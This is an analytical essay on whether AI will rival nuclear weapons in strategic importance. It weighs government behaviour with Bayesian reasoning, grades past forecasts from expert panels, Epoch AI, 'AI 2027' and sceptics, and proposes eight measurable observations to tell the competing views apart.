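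The fact that governments have left frontier models in private hands is clearly stronger evidence against the claim that today's models rival nuclear weapons than against the claim that models will do so within a few years. Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose someone gives the first claim a 30% chance of being true, and thinks the chance that governments would leave the models in private hands is 10% if it is true and 95% if it is false. Seeing the models in private hands should then lower the 30% to about 4%. Governments might well not have acted yet even if the second claim were true. If the chance of that is 70% and the other numbers stay the same, the same observation lowers a 30% belief only to 24%.

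Governments also have a practical reason to leave AI to companies, whatever they think of its importance. The Manhattan Project cost roughly $30 billion in today's money. Four technology companies planned to spend about 24 times as much on capital equipment in 2026 alone, mostly with their own and investors' money. A government that took over the AI laboratories would have to find much of that money and might lose many of the researchers.

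A technology can be strategically important and still be privately owned. Ukraine's army relies heavily on Starlink, the satellite network of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on coverage near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. The following year the Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink services in Ukraine, but it did not take over the satellites.

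## Past forecasts, and the observations that would separate the views

How governments behave now is weak evidence about models that do not yet exist. People have to rely on forecasts about those models, and enough past forecasts can now be checked to show who has been right so far.

### Panels that expected slower progress

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, the general public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a survey in April and May 2026 about when AGI will arrive.

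The survey defines AGI as a system on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert put the chance at 25% by 2039 and 50% by 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Multiplying the experts' medians, which is only approximately valid, gives an overall chance of AGI of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

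The panel also compared AI's likely impact by 2040 with that of past technologies on a ten-level scale. On average, experts gave the highest probability, 35%, to level 8, which includes electricity. They gave 24% to level 9, which includes agriculture, and 11% to level 10, which includes the rise of humans. The remaining 30% or so went to level 7, which includes credit cards, and the levels below it. The panel therefore leans towards the view that AI is like electricity, but gives a large minority chance to a much bigger impact. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, note that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

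But experts on the panel have tended to underestimate the models. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. That is a small sample, but the score still came about five years earlier than the median expert predicted.

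In spring 2026 the median expert expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for the early Mythos model (Naam uses 4 hours). Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. The Riemann Hypothesis is one of those problems, so if the reported proof holds, this happened 14 years before that date.

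An older tournament has a similar record. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* grades the 38 questions that had been settled. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The forecasters also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by 2024, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology.

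Individual forecasters in the tournament did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Their accuracy on short-term questions was also not correlated with how dangerous they thought the century would be, so a good record of forecasting test scores gives little reason to trust someone's view of superintelligence.

A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), objects that even LEAP's "slow progress" scenario for 2030 describes something close to AGI. The objection is exaggerated if that scenario resembles the slow one in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), where AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.

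A more serious problem was that one question asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030. An answer of 25% could mean that a quarter of the panel will certainly choose that scenario, or that there is a one-in-four chance that all of them will. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after critics pointed out an error of this kind, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*.

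### Forecasters who expected fast progress

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* grades the forecasts of 421 people with a very different outlook. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. These are some of their median forecasts for the end of 2025.

| | When the survey began | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
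| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The survey's respondents predicted AI's test scores well, but even these enthusiasts predicted only about half of its revenue, partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did. Respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 were no more accurate than the rest.

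The best-known fast forecast is "AI 2027", a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming and then AI research, and superintelligence follows during 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario put the final acceleration 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would come after about 32 to 51 months, or between late 2027 and mid-2029. The project estimates mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

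The forecasters graded their own predictions, but they did so fairly. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, but they chose a method that gave a lower figure because almost half the predictions concerned computing power. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a forecast of 85%. The scenario gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months, but the project now estimates zero to two months. This error matters most for the nuclear comparison, because a company that is barely ahead cannot give its government a decisive advantage.

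The scenario's predictions for the end of 2026 are nearly due, and the results are mixed. It predicted that the leading company would be earning $55 billion a year, and Anthropic earned at a rate of about $68 billion a year in the third quarter. It also predicted that AI would speed up AI research by a factor of 1.9. METR reports the same factor for Anthropic's overall progress, but attributes only part of it to AI. But a central version of the scenario's model had AI completing tasks that take people three working weeks 80% of the time. That is about 39 times the task length METR measured at that success rate in the spring. At one doubling every four months, AI would reach three weeks about 21 months after that measurement, in early 2028.

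After its forecasts had lengthened during 2025, the project reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that they had become slightly shorter.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an outside review of Aschenbrenner's essay, rates three of his main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong one was that open models would fade, which matters because his argument depends on a lasting lead. Elon Musk was less accurate when he guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single person by around the end of 2025.

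### What the sceptics got right

In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) quotes Musk's guess and gives his own predictions, sorted by confidence. A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. He was right that 2025 would not bring AGI, that AI models would earn little profit, and that agents would stay unreliable outside narrow uses.

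Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* supports Marcus on agents. Newport describes ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes trying to choose an option from a menu on a property website, and says that no agents comparable to the coding agents appeared for other kinds of work.

These forecasts were correct, but some do little to separate the sceptics from their opponents. "AI 2027" described the agents of 2025 as "impressive in theory (and in cherry-picked examples), but in practice unreliable". Marcus and the AI Futures Project expected much the same from that year's agents but disagreed about what would come next.

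Marcus's less certain predictions are more informative. He predicted with medium confidence that American and Chinese models would converge, which fits the short lag of open models, many of which are Chinese. He also thought AI companies' valuations could well start to fall in 2025, but OpenAI's rose from $300 billion in the spring to $500 billion in October. He had already admitted being "flat out wrong about investors" in 2024.

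For 2026, he predicted that AGI would not arrive that year or the next, and that people would remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble. The AGI forecast has held so far. The bubble forecast looks wrong at the moment, but it is hard to refute because he gave no deadline and allowed that valuations might rise before they fell.

The research firm Forrester (2025) predicted that companies would defer a quarter of their planned 2026 AI spending to 2027. Outsiders can't check this properly because they don't see what companies had planned. The roboticist Brooks uses a better method in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, where his predictions run to 1 January 2036 and he scores them publicly every New Year's Day.

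Overall, people who expected fast progress have better predicted models' test performance and revenue, while sceptics have better predicted how soon anyone could rely on agents.

### When an observation is decisive

An observation can separate two views only if they give it different probabilities. To take invented numbers, suppose that one view gives an event an 80% chance and another gives it 40%. If the event happens,

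new odds = old odds × 0.8/0.4,

so the odds in favour of the first view double. Someone who thought the two views equally likely should now favour the first by 2 to 1, or 67%. If the event does not happen, the multiplier is 0.2/0.6, or one third, and the first view drops to 25%. In this case the failure of the prediction is more informative than its success.

The political scientist Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at about zero, while the experts' medians imply about 20% by 2039. Setting aside their different definitions, the absence of AGI by 2039 would support Lindsay's view only slightly, raising the odds in its favour by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25. If AGI arrives before then, Lindsay was almost certainly wrong.

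### Eight observations to watch

The percentages in this table are one illustrative reading of what each position implies, and nobody who holds these positions has endorsed them. One position is that AI would be comparable to nuclear weapons only if much stronger systems arrived. That implies no forecast by itself, so the table uses the version in which such systems arrive by about 2030.

| Measure | Threshold | By end of | Data source | Comparable now | Stronger systems soon | Like electricity | Fad |
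|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use at full cost | Anthropic makes an operating profit for a full year, and its revenue does not fall | 2028 | Audited accounts | 80% | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| Productivity outside software | Output per hour in other US industries grows 1 point a year faster than in 2015–2019, for five years | 2031 | US Bureau of Labor Statistics | 30% | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| Help for novices in biology | Two independent trials of current models each find that AI at least doubles completion | 2028 | Published trials | 80% | 50% | 35% | 10% |
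| Military effect | The side with language models wins at least 16 of 20 otherwise even exercises | 2029 | Defence ministries | 80% | 35% | 15% | 5% |
| Lead over open models | The best closed model stays at least 18 months ahead for a year | 2029 | Epoch AI | 40% | 40% | 10% | 5% |
| Automated AI research | A laboratory progresses at five times its rate before October 2025, for a year | 2029 | METR | 40% | 70% | 15% | 3% |
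| State control | The US or China takes over a leading laboratory, or licenses every frontier release | 2030 | Laws and official orders | 80% | 60% | 20% | 5% |
| Plateau | Capability grows at under a fifth of its 2024–2026 rate for two years | 2030 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 30% | 10% | 35% | 85% |

Some observations in the table would separate the positions much better than others. A profitable year at Anthropic would lower the odds of the fad view against each of the other three by a factor of 8, but would not change the odds among those three. If a laboratory sustained a fivefold speed-up, the odds of "stronger systems soon" against "like electricity" would rise by a factor of 70/15, or about 4.7.

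Multiplying the results of all eight rows would also be wrong, because some of them may share a cause. A collapse in funding, for example, could cause both a plateau and a failure to make a profit, so seeing both would be less informative than seeing two independent results.

#### Money and productivity

Anthropic will have to publish audited accounts every year now that it has sold shares to the public. A profit in those accounts could still be misleading, because some of Anthropic's suppliers are also shareholders and might sell it computing below cost. Its revenue would then cover its own expenses but not the full cost of providing the service. OpenAI would be a harder test of whether revenue can cover costs, because most of its users pay nothing, but it doesn't publish accounts.

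The US government already collects productivity figures by industry, but AI's effect may be too small to see in them. Karger and colleagues summarise economists' estimates of AI's effect on annual growth in total factor productivity, which measures how efficiently an economy uses labour and capital. Daron Acemoglu's estimate is about 0.07 percentage points, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's is 0.5 to 1.3. A gain of half a point would be a large economic success and still miss the table's threshold. Conversely, a recession can raise output per hour for a while if firms lay off their least productive workers first, so the threshold covers five years.

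#### Biology and war

No large laboratory trial has tested novices with the models of 2026. A useful one would have to be much bigger than the trial by Hong and colleagues. If a share p₁ of people succeed without AI and p₂ with it, the number needed in each group for about an 80% chance of detecting the difference is roughly

8 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

If p₁ is 6.6%, as in the earlier trial, and p₂ is twice that, each group needs about 320 people. That is more than twice the size of the whole earlier trial. Even a clear result could be misleading, because completing set exercises is much easier than making a weapon.

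Nobody yet publishes figures on how much language models help in war, but 20 exercises would be enough to detect a large effect. If the model made no difference, the side using it would win 16 or more by luck only about 0.6% of the time. The main danger is selective publication, since a defence ministry might announce a success and classify a failure, or do the opposite to hide a real advantage.

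#### The lead and the speed of research

Epoch AI already tracks the lead over open models, which was about four months in May 2026. The lead could grow without a breakthrough, for example if Chinese companies chose to stop publishing their models or governments told them to stop. The measured lead could also be smaller than the real one if laboratories held back their best models.

METR can measure the speed of research only at laboratories that give it access. A fivefold speed-up could also come partly from more chips and staff, so METR would again have to separate out those effects.

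The AI Futures Project uses a different milestone, an "Automated Coder", which is an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition is vivid but hard to measure, because no company will face that choice and managers might not know which option they would pick.

#### Governments and plateaus

Official orders are normally public, though some could be secret. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts whether the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds, which is a milder step than the one in the table. The median expert gave this a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2030.

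On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count because the models had already been released. Like the Atomic Energy Act, it shut out allies, but it left Anthropic in control of the models. Even a full government takeover might reflect fear, or a quarrel with a company, more than secret knowledge of what its models can do.

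Epoch AI's capabilities index would show a plateau, provided its tests stayed hard enough to measure further gains. Laboratories might also withhold their best models for safety reasons, so that public progress stopped while private progress continued. For the fad view to be right, progress must plateau in the models developers are able to build, but outsiders mostly see the models that are sold.

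### Events that would settle less than they seem

A crash in AI shares would be weak evidence that AI is a fad, though the press would report it as proof, because every position in the table could allow a substantial chance of one. A crash could still matter to states. Lindsay thinks a financial crisis after a sudden retreat from AI might do more harm to global security than any intelligence explosion.

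One high test score is equally weak evidence. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 took first place on a leaderboard for web development. The State of AI Report (2026) judged that it led on one major task, but that the lead was not overall or sustained. Even if a model came first on every test, much of the economic argument would remain open. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about AI's long-run economic effects mainly because they have different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive.

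Cybercrime losses, which the FBI publishes every year, are a weak test of these views. They came to nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects $50 billion in 2028 if AI progresses rapidly and $35 billion if it progresses slowly. But the total had already doubled in three years, it includes only what victims report, and ordinary fraud can push it up. Newport, who considers superintelligence a fairy tale, also expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", so rising losses would not refute him.

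The median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 an event driven by AI will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage. Panellists most often expect it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. An accident that killed 50 people would not by itself show that AI is comparable to nuclear weapons, since railways and electricity have caused accidents on that scale. People would probably still treat it as AI's equivalent of Hiroshima.

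The median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period at 0.08% by 2030 if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. By 2100, the estimates are 2% and 10%. An accident that killed 50 people would not show whether AI was progressing slowly or rapidly.
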